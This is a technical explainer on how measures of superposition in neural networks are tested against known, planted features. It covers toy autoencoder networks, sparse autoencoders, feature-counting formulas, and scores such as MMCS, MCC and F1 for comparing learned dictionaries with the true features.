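# Testing Measures of Superposition on Networks with Known Features

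## What do measures of superposition claim, and why test them on known features?

A neural network is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of N numbers, called the activation vector, which is a point in a space of N dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the layer represents, such as a sentence being in French or a patch of an image containing a curve. Much research on how trained networks work assumes that each feature has its own direction in that space, and that when several features are present at once, the activation vector is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The usual measures of superposition rely on this hypothesis, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), discusses representations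 that may not fit it, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in some language models.

A space of N dimensions has room for only N directions at right angles to one another. If the angles only need to be close to right angles, the number of directions can grow exponentially with N, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). But features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Activity in one looks like faint activity in the other, and whatever reads the vector has to tolerate the false signal or filter it out.

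High sparsity keeps this interference low. The sparsity S of a feature is the probability that it is zero on a given input. A feature disturbs its neighbours only on inputs where it fires, and when features fire rarely, two overlapping ones seldom fire together. The active count (L0) is the average number of features that are non-zero on one input, so a hundred features with S = 0.99 have an active count of one.

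Researchers began studying superposition largely because it would explain polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several unrelated things. But such neurons can also occur without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features, each on its own neuron, and rotate the pair of directions by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. A superposition estimator, meaning any procedure that calculates a number of features or of features per dimension from weights or activations, therefore has to work from directions rather than from a count of polysemantic neurons.

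### Two features on one axis

Shi and colleagues solve the smallest case exactly, with two features and a single dimension. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and otherwise absent (0). The first points up the axis and the second points down it, so the layer holds one number, h = f₁ − f₂. The estimate of the first feature is ReLU(h) and the estimate of the second is ReLU(−h), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

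If neither feature is present, h is 0 and both readings are correct. If only the first is present, h is 1; if only the second, h is −1; again both readings are correct. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they cancel, h is 0, and the decoder returns two absences. That happens with probability p² and spoils both readings, so the expected squared error is 2p². The alternative is to give the whole axis to the first feature and always guess zero for the second, at an expected error of p. With p = 0.05, sharing costs 0.005 and dropping a feature costs 0.05. Sharing wins whenever p is below one half. (The comparison flatters sharing a little. Guessing the second feature's average instead of zero cuts the cost of dropping it to p(1 − p), and the break-even point moves to one third.)

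Even a simple count of the features on the axis depends on the decoder and on how much of each feature's variance it must recover. At p = 0.05, the ReLU decoder accounts for about 95 per cent of the variance of each feature, and this share approaches 100 per cent as p falls. The best linear decoder accounts for exactly half, however rare the features are. If the threshold is 90 per cent, the axis therefore holds two features with the ReLU decoder and none with the linear one.

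### Sparse autoencoders

The example starts from known directions. A trained network comes with no such list, so researchers have to estimate one, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a one-layer model that learns to rebuild activation vectors from a few entries of a dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. For an activation vector a, the encoder and the decoder compute

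z = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder produces D numbers, the latents, most of which should be zero on any one input. Each latent has a direction, namely its column of W_dec, and these columns make up the dictionary. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their values. In the oldest version, training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so a larger λ lowers the active count (a count that applies to latents as it does to features) but worsens the reconstruction. The penalty also pushes latent values down even when the pattern of firing stays the same, so the latents tend to understate how strongly a feature is present, and an estimator that adds up latent values has the same bias.

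Six variants recur in experiments with planted features, where the experimenter sets each feature's direction or input coordinate, firing rate and strength. The variants differ mainly in how they impose sparsity.

- L1 is the version above, with its penalty on the sum of absolute values.
- TopK drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the others to zero.
- BatchTopK, which *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) introduced, applies the limit to a whole batch, so that one input may use more latents than another.
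- JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and zeroes any value below it.
- Matryoshka requires the first few latents to rebuild the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on, which pushes general features to the front.
- Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time, each time the one that best fits what the earlier picks have left over.

In every variant, researchers choose the dictionary's width D before training. OpenAI's researchers fitted 16 million latents to activations of GPT-4, but this doesn't show that the layer had 16 million features. Shi and colleagues report that no study has identified a correct width, and that latents fitted at one width split into latents fitted at another. The dictionary's size is therefore not a measurement, and getting one requires a further rule for turning the dictionary into a number.

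### Three different numbers

Measures of superposition do not all estimate the same quantity. Some estimate the number of features a network represents. When the weights that map features to dimensions are available, Elhage and colleagues sum the squares of these weights. Each feature the network represents adds about 1 to the sum and each feature it ignores adds about 0, so the total is roughly the number of features represented.

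Other estimators compute an effective number of features, which gives less weight to rare or weak ones. The main example is effective features, F, from *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025). F is the exponential of the entropy of the latents' shares of total activation. Bereska and colleagues interpret it as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the same features without interference.

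Either number can then be expressed as a ratio with the number of dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on a large supply of equally important and equally sparse features, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features learned, so the ratio described the solution better than the count did. Bereska and colleagues report F/N and treat values above 1 as superposition.

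These quantities can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layer. For example, a layer with 40 dimensions might represent 100 features, of which 30 share nearly all the activation equally and the other 70 hardly ever fire. The literal number of features is 100, or 2.5 per dimension, which is superposition by definition. The effective number is a little over 30, or less than one per dimension, which on the second reading means no superposition. Both figures are correct, so a test of an estimator must first specify which quantity it is supposed to estimate.

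### Why real networks cannot settle it

Checking any of the three numbers requires a list of the true features, which nobody has for a language model. The sum of squared weights doesn't help there, because it works only when each column of the weight matrix belongs to a known feature. It also changes when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes the same distinction, stating that exact measurement is possible in toy models and impossible in real ones. An SAE returns a list, but Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, argue that without a reference no one can tell whether its latents are genuine features or by-products of the reconstruction. Low reconstruction error is weak evidence that the latents are genuine, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions.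 Agreement between two estimators would also be weak evidence if both relied on the same dictionary. Shi and colleagues found no trained network for which anyone had reported how many features per dimension a stated decoder could recover from a stated list.

So researchers turn to cases in which they hold the list themselves. There are two kinds.

### Toy networks

A toy network squeezes M known features through N dimensions, with M larger than N, and tries to get them back. In the design of Elhage and colleagues the input x is simply the list of M feature values. Each value is zero with probability S and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance. The network computes

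h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

and training minimises, over many inputs,

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, the weight on its reconstruction error in the loss. The hidden vector h represents the activation vector in a real network. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. This is unambiguous because the model uses the transpose of the same matrix to reconstruct the features from h.

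The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile. Without it, the network can do no better than keep the N most important features at right angles and drop the others. The ReLU sets negative outputs to zero, so negative overlap between features causes no error when only one is active. A slightly negative bias b lets it remove small positive overlaps too. For example, if three features lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, the network recovers any one of them exactly, at any strength, when it is active alone, but all three at equal strength add up to zero and look like an empty input. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) makes part of this rigorous, with upper and lower bounds on the loss that are tight when features are very sparse.

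The experimenter sets M, N, the sparsities and the importances, but training determines the geometry. Training may place features in opposite pairs, as on the single axis, or arrange them in triangles and pentagons, and it may leave some out. A toy network therefore has two correct feature counts, the planted count (the M input features) and the represented count (the features the network kept). An estimator that uses only h cannot reasonably be expected to detect features the network left out. Experimenters control the degree of superposition indirectly, by raising S, which leads the network to pack in more features.

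### Synthetic activations

The other test bed does without a trained network. The experimenter draws M directions d₁ to d_M in N dimensions, each of length 1, and builds every activation vector as a sum:

a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_M d_M + b

Most of the coefficients c are zero on any one sample. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, gives each feature its own firing probability. For each sample, the program selects which features fire, draws a strength for each from a bell curve cut off at zero, then adds up the scaled directions and a constant vector b. The typical overlap between random directions is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions, and an optional step pushes the directions further apart. The standard configuration has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a little over 21 per dimension, with an active count of 34.

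Here the experimenter sets the geometry and no feature can be lost in training, so the true feature count is the number planted. The method also works at sizes far beyond the usual toy network. Those of Elhage and colleagues ranged from two features in one dimension to 400 features in 30 dimensions. However, a toy network learns its directions together with a decoder that can read them, while random directions are not optimised for any decoder, so the methods under test may be unable to recover some of the planted features.

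Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. Its features are directions by construction, which is the case sparse autoencoders are designed to handle, so a method that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. A method that succeeds may still fail on a language model, whose features may fire in different patterns or may not be single directions at all. Korznikov and colleagues add that neither test bed processes natural language. As a compromise, they propose a small language model trained on children's stories in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward block can fire at once, so that the neurons themselves can serve as the known reference. This requires accepting the neurons as the features, and the evidence for doing so is that people and other models can easily describe them.

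### Two links to check

For an estimator that uses an SAE to work, the dictionary has to find the features and the formula has to turn the dictionary into the right number. Bereska and colleagues accept that the result depends on the autoencoder, and expect better autoencoders to give more accurate measurements. But Shi and colleagues want the known artefacts of autoencoders accounted for before anyone treats such a count as a fact about the network.

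A correct total does not show that both links hold. Suppose an experimenter plants ten features, and the dictionary finds eight of them but splits two of the eight into two latents each. The dictionary then has ten active latents, so a formula that counts active latents gives the right total even though the dictionary is wrong. Conversely, a formula that discounts rare features gives about 30 for a flawless dictionary of the 100 features in the 40-dimensional layer. In some settings, a literal count of latents cannot be correct. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend dictionaries of 4,096 latents for their 16,384 features, reasoning that real dictionaries also have fewer latents than there are features. Counting the latents in such a dictionary can give at most 4,096.

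Researchers can test the links separately when the features are planted. They can test the first by comparing the dictionary's directions with the planted ones, which doesn't require the formula. They can test the second without an autoencoder by applying the formula to the planted features and their true activations.

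## How many planted features does a toy network keep when they differ in importance?

The number of planted features a network represents depends on their sparsity as well as their importance. Elhage and colleagues show this with five features of decreasing importance in two dimensions. When the features are dense, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it keeps four, as two pairs of opposite vectors, and drops the least important. At 90 per cent it keeps all five, in a pentagon. An estimator should return the represented count, which is two, four and five in these cases, rather than the planted count, which is always five.

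The pattern holds in larger networks. With 20 features in five dimensions and importance falling as 0.7^i, a network trained on dense data keeps the five most important features. As sparsity rises, the less important features start to share dimensions before the most important ones do.

### The phase diagram

A trained network may leave a feature out, store it in superposition, or give it a dimension of its own. To map where each outcome occurs, Elhage and colleagues returned to the case of two features and one dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1, varied the second's from 0.1 to 10, and varied the firing probability of both from 1 down to 0.01. At each combination they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss, and averaged the rest. The outcomes fall into regions with sharp borders, like the phases of a substance on a chart of pressure and temperature.

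They compared this map with a calculation of the loss for three sets of weights: [1, 0], which drops the second feature, [0, 1], which drops the first, and [1, −1], which stores the two in opposite directions. The border is easy to work out for features whose strength is uniform between 0 and 1. Let p = 1 − S be the firing probability and let the second feature have importance I, no greater than 1. A network that drops it can still output its average, so the expected cost is I times its variance:

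I (p/3 − p²/4)

If the two share the axis in opposite directions, with no bias, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values whenever both fire, and the expected cost is

(1 + I) p²/6

Sharing gives a lower loss when p < 4I / (2 + 5I), where p is the fraction of inputs on which each feature fires and I is the second feature's importance relative to the first. This threshold is about 57 per cent for equally important features and 16 per cent when the second is a tenth as important. The loss curves with and without sharing cross at an angle, so the best weights jump from one arrangement to the other at the threshold.

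With three features in two dimensions, the network can also give the third feature a whole dimension and make the other two share the remaining one, if the third is important enough. So how the network represents a feature depends on its importance relative to the others as well as on sparsity.

How often a feature fires also affects whether the network keeps it, even when all the features are equally important. Five equally important features that each fire on 5 per cent of inputs form a regular pentagon in two dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one of them rarer, its neighbours moved towards it, and below some rate the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs, with the rare feature's vector at zero. Dictionaries also have difficulty with rare features, but this feature is already missing from the activations a dictionary is given.

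Shi and colleagues point out that such diagrams show the solutions training reached, which may not be the best available. They also report a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the original work, that found a solution missing from the list of three. If the network has no bias, the features are dense and both are important, the two weights can settle near 1/√2 each, with the same sign. The hidden number is then proportional to the sum of the two features, and the network outputs half that sum for both. McGrath calls this the "confused feature" regime. It makes the number of features kept hard to count, because the network retains some information about both features but not enough to distinguish them.

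### Measures calculated from the weights

The interference matrix WᵀW shows which features the network kept. It is M × M, and the entry for features i and j is the dot product Wᵢ · Wⱼ. The diagonal entries are the squared lengths ‖Wᵢ‖². The off-diagonal entries show how strongly one feature's activity affects another's output before the bias and the ReLU are applied.

Adding up the diagonal gives the squared Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F², which is the sum of squared weights from the previous section. Dividing it by N gives an estimate of the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues plotted the inverse, N/‖W‖_F², which is the average number of dimensions per feature.

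They also defined a figure for each feature, its dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum includes feature i, so the denominator is ‖Wᵢ‖² plus the squared projections of the other features onto Ŵᵢ. If those projections are all zero, Dᵢ is 1. If two features are opposite unit vectors, which Elhage and colleagues call an antipodal pair, and no other feature projects onto them, each has Dᵢ = 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5.

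The pentagon takes one more step. Five unit vectors lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart, so from any one of them two neighbours are at 72 degrees and the other two at 144. The cosines are 0.309 and −0.809, and each row of the interference matrix contains 1, then 0.309 twice and −0.809 twice. The denominator is therefore

1 + 2(0.309²) + 2(0.809²) = 1 + 0.19 + 1.31 = 2.5

and Dᵢ = 1/2.5 = 0.4. The squared Frobenius norm is 5, which over two dimensions makes 2.5 features per dimension. The two measures agree because each is the other's inverse here.

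The five dimensionalities Dᵢ add up to 2, the number of dimensions. The sum equals the number of dimensions in any efficient arrangement, however many features there are, so it can't serve as a feature count. The individual values are useful for identifying the features' geometry. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, the values clustered at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, which correspond to tetrahedra, triangles, antipodal pairs, pentagons and square antiprisms (eight points in three dimensions).

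The feature vectors in a trained pentagon are longer than 1, so the squared Frobenius norm overcounts the features. With unit vectors, a feature firing at strength 1 would add 0.309 to the output of each of its two neighbours. A negative bias removes this leakage but also lowers the active feature's output, so training lengthens the vectors to compensate. If the network removed all the leakage at strength 1 and still gave the active feature an output of 1, each squared length would be about 1.45, and the squared Frobenius norm would be 7.2 for five features.

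### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, explain the three outcomes as the division of a limited budget. They define the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

This is Dᵢ with the numerator and denominator multiplied by ‖Wᵢ‖², so the two quantities are identical. They set Cᵢ to 0 for a feature whose vector is zero, and prove that the capacities of all features sum to at most the number of dimensions. They also note that if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between feature i and its reconstruction by WᵀW alone, with no ReLU. This is why each feature in an antipodal pair scores 0.5, the share of variance that a linear decoder recovers from two features on one axis.

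If extra capacity never makes the loss worse, the best allocation uses all the available capacity, and moving a little from one feature to another cannot improve it. So all features with a partial share must benefit equally from a little more. A feature stays at 1 if it would benefit more than this common amount even when it already has a whole dimension, and at 0 if it would benefit less even from its first bit of capacity. Superposition also requires diminishing returns. If each further bit of capacity reduced the loss more than the last, the network would do best to concentrate it, and every feature would end at 0 or 1.

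To find out when returns diminish, Scherlis and colleagues solve a small network with squared activations. Its target is a weighted sum of squared features, Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i, and its expected loss is

(k − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first term penalises vectors of the wrong length and the second penalises overlap. The constant k is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature that has been scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and it is higher for features that fire rarely. For strengths spread uniformly around zero, k = 1.8/p, so as features become sparser the first term dominates and overlap is penalised relatively little. At the minimum, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is above a cut-off t, nothing if it is below 2t/(k − 1), and a share of a dimension if it is in between. The cut-off t is set so that the capacities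 add up to N. Features share dimensions only if k exceeds 3, which in the uniform case means they fire on fewer than 60 per cent of inputs.

A toy network has three dimensions in which to represent six features, five of them with importance 1. If features fire on 30 per cent of inputs, the network does not represent the sixth when its importance is below 0.53 and gives it a whole dimension when its importance is above 1.56. If they fire on 5 per cent, these limits move to 0.09 and 2.3. Sparsity therefore does much more to get unimportant features represented than to make important ones share dimensions. However rare the features become, a sixth feature with importance above 2.5 still has its own dimension.

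These limits apply to a network that computes a function of its inputs, and they do not carry over to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, which reconstructs its inputs. When Scherlis and colleagues trained both kinds on six features in three dimensions, the reconstructing network kept a feature in superposition even when that feature was orders of magnitude more important than the others. The feature's capacity also stayed near 1/2 across a wide region, presumably because it was in an antipodal pair, whereas capacity in the other network changed smoothly. The budget argument explains why there are three outcomes and why so many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1, but it doesn't predict how many features a given toy network will keep.

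### A network that kept 22 features out of 32

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, a July 2026 preprint, independent researcher Bal (2026) trained the toy network on 32 features in eight dimensions, with S = 0.95 and importance 0.9^i. The network represented the 22 most important features well and dropped the other ten, whose columns of W shrank almost to zero. The cutoff was at about a tenth of the highest importance.

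The experimenter planted four features per dimension, but the trained network represents only 2.75. Each input activates an average of 1.6 planted features, of which the network represents 1.1. An estimator that returned 32, the number of planted features, would overcount the represented features by almost half.

The most important feature shared a dimension with the sixth, and their vectors were almost exactly opposite (cosine −0.9999). The second and ninth features also had opposite vectors. This fits what Scherlis and colleagues saw in the reconstructing network, and it shows that even the most important features can be in superposition when the data are sparse.

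The represented count can also change when the data stay the same. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained toy networks with 10 to 100 dimensions on 1,000 features whose frequency falls with rank. They varied only the weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. With strong decay, the networks represented roughly as many features as they had dimensions. With weak decay, or with negative decay that pulls every vector towards length 1, they represented nearly all 1,000. Negative decay partly imposes this result, because the count depends on the vectors' lengths. The experimenter therefore has to get the correct count from the trained weights, since even a full description of the planted data doesn't determine it.

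### Equal importance, and a missing unit vector

In a second experiment, Bal gave all features the same importance, fixed the hidden layer at 20 dimensions, and varied the sparsity and the number of features. The table shows the share of features that Bal classed as "dedicated" (dimensionality above 0.9), averaged over three runs.

| Sparsity S | 20 features | 40 features | 80 features | 160 features |
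|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The results are broadly as expected. Features never share dimensions when the network has room for all of them, but when it has too little room, they share once they are sparse. However, the "dedicated" label can't be taken literally in some cells. The top right cell classes all 160 features as dedicated, although at most 20 of them can have a dimension each in a 20-dimensional network. The results also don't match the caption's claim that superposition takes over at lower sparsity when there are more features per dimension. At S = 0.30, the change is far advanced with 40 features but has not begun with 80 or 160.

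The likely cause is the formula. Bal's version of dimensionality leaves out the unit vector:

‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

Bal's ratio equals Dᵢ divided by ‖Wᵢ‖². The two measures agree for vectors of length 1, so Bal's ratio gives the expected values of 1 for orthogonal features and 0.5 for an antipodal pair. They differ for other lengths. On dense data the toy network behaves almost like a linear one, and the best linear solution makes WᵀW a projection, a matrix that is its own square. For any projection, Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² equals ‖Wᵢ‖², so Bal's ratio is 1 for every feature regardless of the geometry. The original Dᵢ would average 20/160, or 0.125. In these cells the network has kept 20 mixtures of the inputs and represents each single feature only at partial strength.

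The same omission lies behind Bal's warning that anyone who uses dimensionality should check ‖Wᵢ‖² too. If two unit vectors are at right angles and a third vector has both coordinates equal to one millionth, the third feature has practically vanished, yet Bal's ratio gives it a score of 1. The original formula, which uses a unit vector for feature i's direction, gives about two trillionths, so it handles the vanished feature correctly in this example. Bal's advice still holds when a tiny vector is at right angles to all the others, because nothing shares its direction and the original Dᵢ is also 1.

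Bal's check proved useful in the bottom right cell, where the network kept all 160 features at S = 0.99 even though each scored about 0.08, below the 0.1 that Bal took as a sign of dropping. Their mean squared length was about 1.40, more than that of a feature with its own dimension, and the reconstruction loss was low. Each feature overlapped slightly with very many others. Bal calls this "diffuse sharing" and leaves open whether it is a separate phase. Multiplying 0.08 by 1.40 gives the original dimensionality, about 0.11, which is above the threshold and close to the equal share of 0.125. The formula therefore makes the features look dropped, but it doesn't create the overlap between them.

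The Frobenius measure errs in the other direction in this cell and overcounts the features. The 160 squared lengths average 1.40, so it gives 224 features, or 11.2 per dimension, although the network received only 160. The lengthened vectors of the pentagon cause the same error on a smaller scale.

### Under-training that looks like superposition

The 20-feature column of the table is a control, since 20 dimensions have room for 20 features and the features should not overlap in a fully trained network. In Bal's first attempt, with 1,500 training steps, about 8 per cent of these features still counted as superposed at S = 0.95, and about 82 per cent at S = 0.99. After 8,000 steps every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero.

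The network learns sparse features slowly because they seldom appear. At S = 0.99, about four in five inputs to this network contain no active feature, so they contribute no gradient to the weights. If sparse runs get only as many steps as dense data needs, training ends while the feature vectors still overlap from their random initialization. Experimenters expect superposition at high sparsity, so they can easily mistake this leftover overlap for it.

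Bal could spot the error because the correct answer for that column was already known. With 40 or more features, nobody knows the right geometry in advance, so the practical test is whether longer training changes the result. Liu and colleagues trained for 20,000 to 80,000 steps. More steps may still not be enough, because a network can settle in a poor arrangement. Elhage and colleagues got clean pentagons only by fitting each network several times and keeping the one with the lowest loss.

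### Which count to use as the reference

The most direct way to measure how many features a toy network keeps is to count those whose vectors are longer than some threshold. Liu and colleagues require a length above 1/2, while Bal treats a feature as dropped if its squared length is below 0.1 (a length of about 0.32). Both rules give the same count when the lengths cluster near 0 and 1, as Liu and colleagues found in their networks.

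*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) counts features without a threshold by using the participation ratio of their vectors' lengths, which is the square of the sum of the lengths divided by the sum of their squares. This ratio equals the number of features if all the vectors have the same length, and a feature with a short vector adds less than one. Unlike the Frobenius norm, it doesn't change when all the weights are multiplied by a constant. Like the entropy-based count, it gives an effective number of features, so it suits estimators of that number.

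The table applies these references to five cases. The last case is invented and has twelve vectors at right angles to each other in twelve dimensions, eight of length 1 and four of length 0.4.

| Case | Longer than 1/2 | Squared Frobenius norm | Participation ratio | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair, 1 dimension | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Confused pair, 1 dimension | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Pentagon of unit vectors, 2 dimensions | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.4 |
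| 160 features, 20 dimensions, S = 0.99 | about 160 | 224 | about 160 | 0.11 |
| Eight full and four weak vectors, 12 dimensions | 8 | 8.6 | 10.7 | 1 |

The Frobenius norm counts features reliably only when the represented features have length close to 1. Elhage and colleagues used it for features of equal importance, and Bereska and colleagues, who adopt it as a baseline, note that its inventors did not intend it as a general measure. Dᵢ measures how much of a dimension a particular feature has to itself. Because it squares every overlap, it ignores signs and cannot distinguish the first two rows. The interference matrix does distinguish them, with an off-diagonal entry of −1 in the first and +0.5 in the second.

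For the weak vectors in the last row, the right count depends on whether we are counting features the network reconstructs or features its activations contain. The toy network's own decoder outputs only 16 per cent (0.4²) of the true value of each weak feature, which removes less than a third of the squared error, so the network reconstructs eight features. But nothing else overlaps with the weak features' directions, so a linear decoder that is free to rescale its output would recover all four exactly. The activations therefore contain twelve features, which is also the count that Bal's lower threshold gives. An estimator that sees only activations has no access to the network's decoder, so a fair test should compare its estimate with twelve, or use a network with no features of intermediate length.

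## How is a learned dictionary scored against the planted features?

Researchers can score a learned dictionary by checking whether its latents' directions match the planted directions, or whether each latent fires on exactly the inputs that contain its feature. Most scores cover only one of these, and a dictionary can do well on one while failing the other.

Below, fᵢ is the direction of planted feature i and wⱼ is the direction of latent j. Both have length 1, so their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. There are M planted features and D latents. For a toy network, M is the represented count.

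### Scores that compare directions

In 2022, researchers at Conjecture, an AI safety company, tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic activations and scored them by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS):

MMCS = (1/M) Σᵢ maxⱼ (fᵢ · wⱼ)

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) is the cosine similarity between each planted feature and its closest latent, averaged over the features. Latents that are not the closest match for any feature do not affect the score. Conjecture found that MMCS stayed high even when the dictionary had eight times as many latents as planted features, so a high score is little help in estimating the number of planted features.

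MMCS also allows one latent to be the closest match for several features. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) prevents this by pairing features with latents one to one, choosing the pairs that give the highest total:

MCC = (1/min(D, M)) Σ |fᵢ · wⱼ|, summed over the pairs

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) used MCC to test dictionaries on 16 planted features in eight dimensions, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adopted it for their benchmark. Only pairs of a feature and a latent count towards MCC, so if there are more of one than the other, the unpaired ones do not lower the score.

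The recovery rate is the share of planted features that have a latent above some cosine threshold τ:

recovery rate = (number of features i with maxⱼ |fᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ τ) / M

A threshold of 0.9 allows an angle of up to 26 degrees between a feature and its match. Features without a close match lower the recovery rate, but extra latents don't. One latent can also count as the match for two features.

Uniqueness starts from the latents instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso find the planted feature closest to each latent, count the distinct features found, and divide by D. Duplicate latents therefore lower the score. The measure has no minimum cosine, so a latent far from every feature still counts as tracking one. It also doesn't penalise planted features that no latent tracks.

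### A worked example

Suppose the planted features f₁, f₂ and f₃ are at right angles, and the dictionary has four latents: f₁, f₁ again, f₂, and the mixture 0.8f₂ + 0.6f₃. The highest cosines for the three features are 1, 1 and 0.6, so MMCS is 2.6/3, or 0.87. The best one-to-one pairing uses the same three cosines, so MCC is also 0.87. At a threshold of 0.9, the dictionary recovers two of the three features. The closest features to the four latents are f₁, f₁, f₂ and f₂, so uniqueness is 2/4. All four latents are live (they fire on some inputs), so counting live latents gives 4, although there are only 3 planted features.

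The table adds three other dictionaries for the same three features.

| Dictionary | MMCS | MCC | Recovery at 0.9 | Uniqueness | Live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁, f₁, f₂, 0.8f₂ + 0.6f₃ | 0.87 | 0.87 | 2 of 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| f₁, f₁, (f₂ + f₃)/√2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 3 |
| f₁ | 0.33 | 1 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| f₁, f₁, f₂, f₂, f₃, f₃ | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0.5 | 6 |

The second dictionary recovers only f₁ and merges the other two features into a single latent, which is matched to both features in MMCS but only one in MCC. MCC is perfect for the last two dictionaries, whose counts are 1 and 6. So none of the four direction scores is enough on its own to determine whether a count of latents is right.

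### What random directions score

Random latents are also somewhat similar to the planted features, and very similar when the space has few dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the squared cosine between two random directions in N dimensions follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (N − 1)/2. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 4,096 random latents therefore has an absolute cosine of only about 0.14 with a given feature. In eight dimensions, the closest of 128 random latents has an average absolute cosine of about 0.83, and it exceeds 0.9 for about 11 per cent of features. An MMCS of 0.83 would therefore be strong evidence of learning in the 768-dimensional case but no evidence in the eight-dimensional one.

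Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found a similar problem in another version of MCC, which correlates the latents' values with the features' values over a set of samples. When there were half as many latents as samples, random numbers scored 0.83. They recommend reporting a random encoder's score next to the real encoder's. An encoder that kept only one of ten factors still scored 1, which confirmed that MCC ignores missing features. Correlated features inflated this version too. As the correlation between the true factors approached 1, the score of an encoder that mixed them all together also approached 1.

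A learned dictionary can also be compared with other learned dictionaries. Song and colleagues trained five autoencoders from different random starts and calculated MCC between their dictionaries. This agreement followed the same trend as MCC against the planted features and ended at a similar value. But they had set the dictionary size to the planted number of features and, for their TopK autoencoders, k to the true number of active features. The result therefore does not show that agreement would be a good guide when both numbers are unknown.

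### Scores that compare firing

To score firing, a researcher treats each latent as a detector for one planted feature. Precision P is the share of the latent's firings that occur when the feature is present. Recall R is the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent fires. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any latent value above zero as firing, so a faint false activation counts against a latent as much as a strong one. They match each latent to the planted feature closest in direction and average the F1 scores over the latents. This average does not reliably detect duplicates. If both copies of f₁ in the worked example fire exactly when f₁ is present, each has an F1 of 1. If each copy instead fires on a different half of the inputs containing f₁, each has perfect precision but a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

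The average also leaves out any planted feature that has no latent. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built an ideal dictionary for the benchmark with 16,384 planted features. Each of its 4,096 latents had exactly the same direction as one of the first 4,096 features and fired exactly when that feature did. MCC and F1 were therefore both 1, although the dictionary lacked three-quarters of the planted features. A recovery rate over all the features would have been about 0.25.

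Trained dictionaries can also score well on direction but worse on firing. Chanin found that MCC stayed high when autoencoders used many active latents, while F1 usually peaked and then declined as the number of active latents increased. Extra firings reduce precision even if they leave the directions unchanged.

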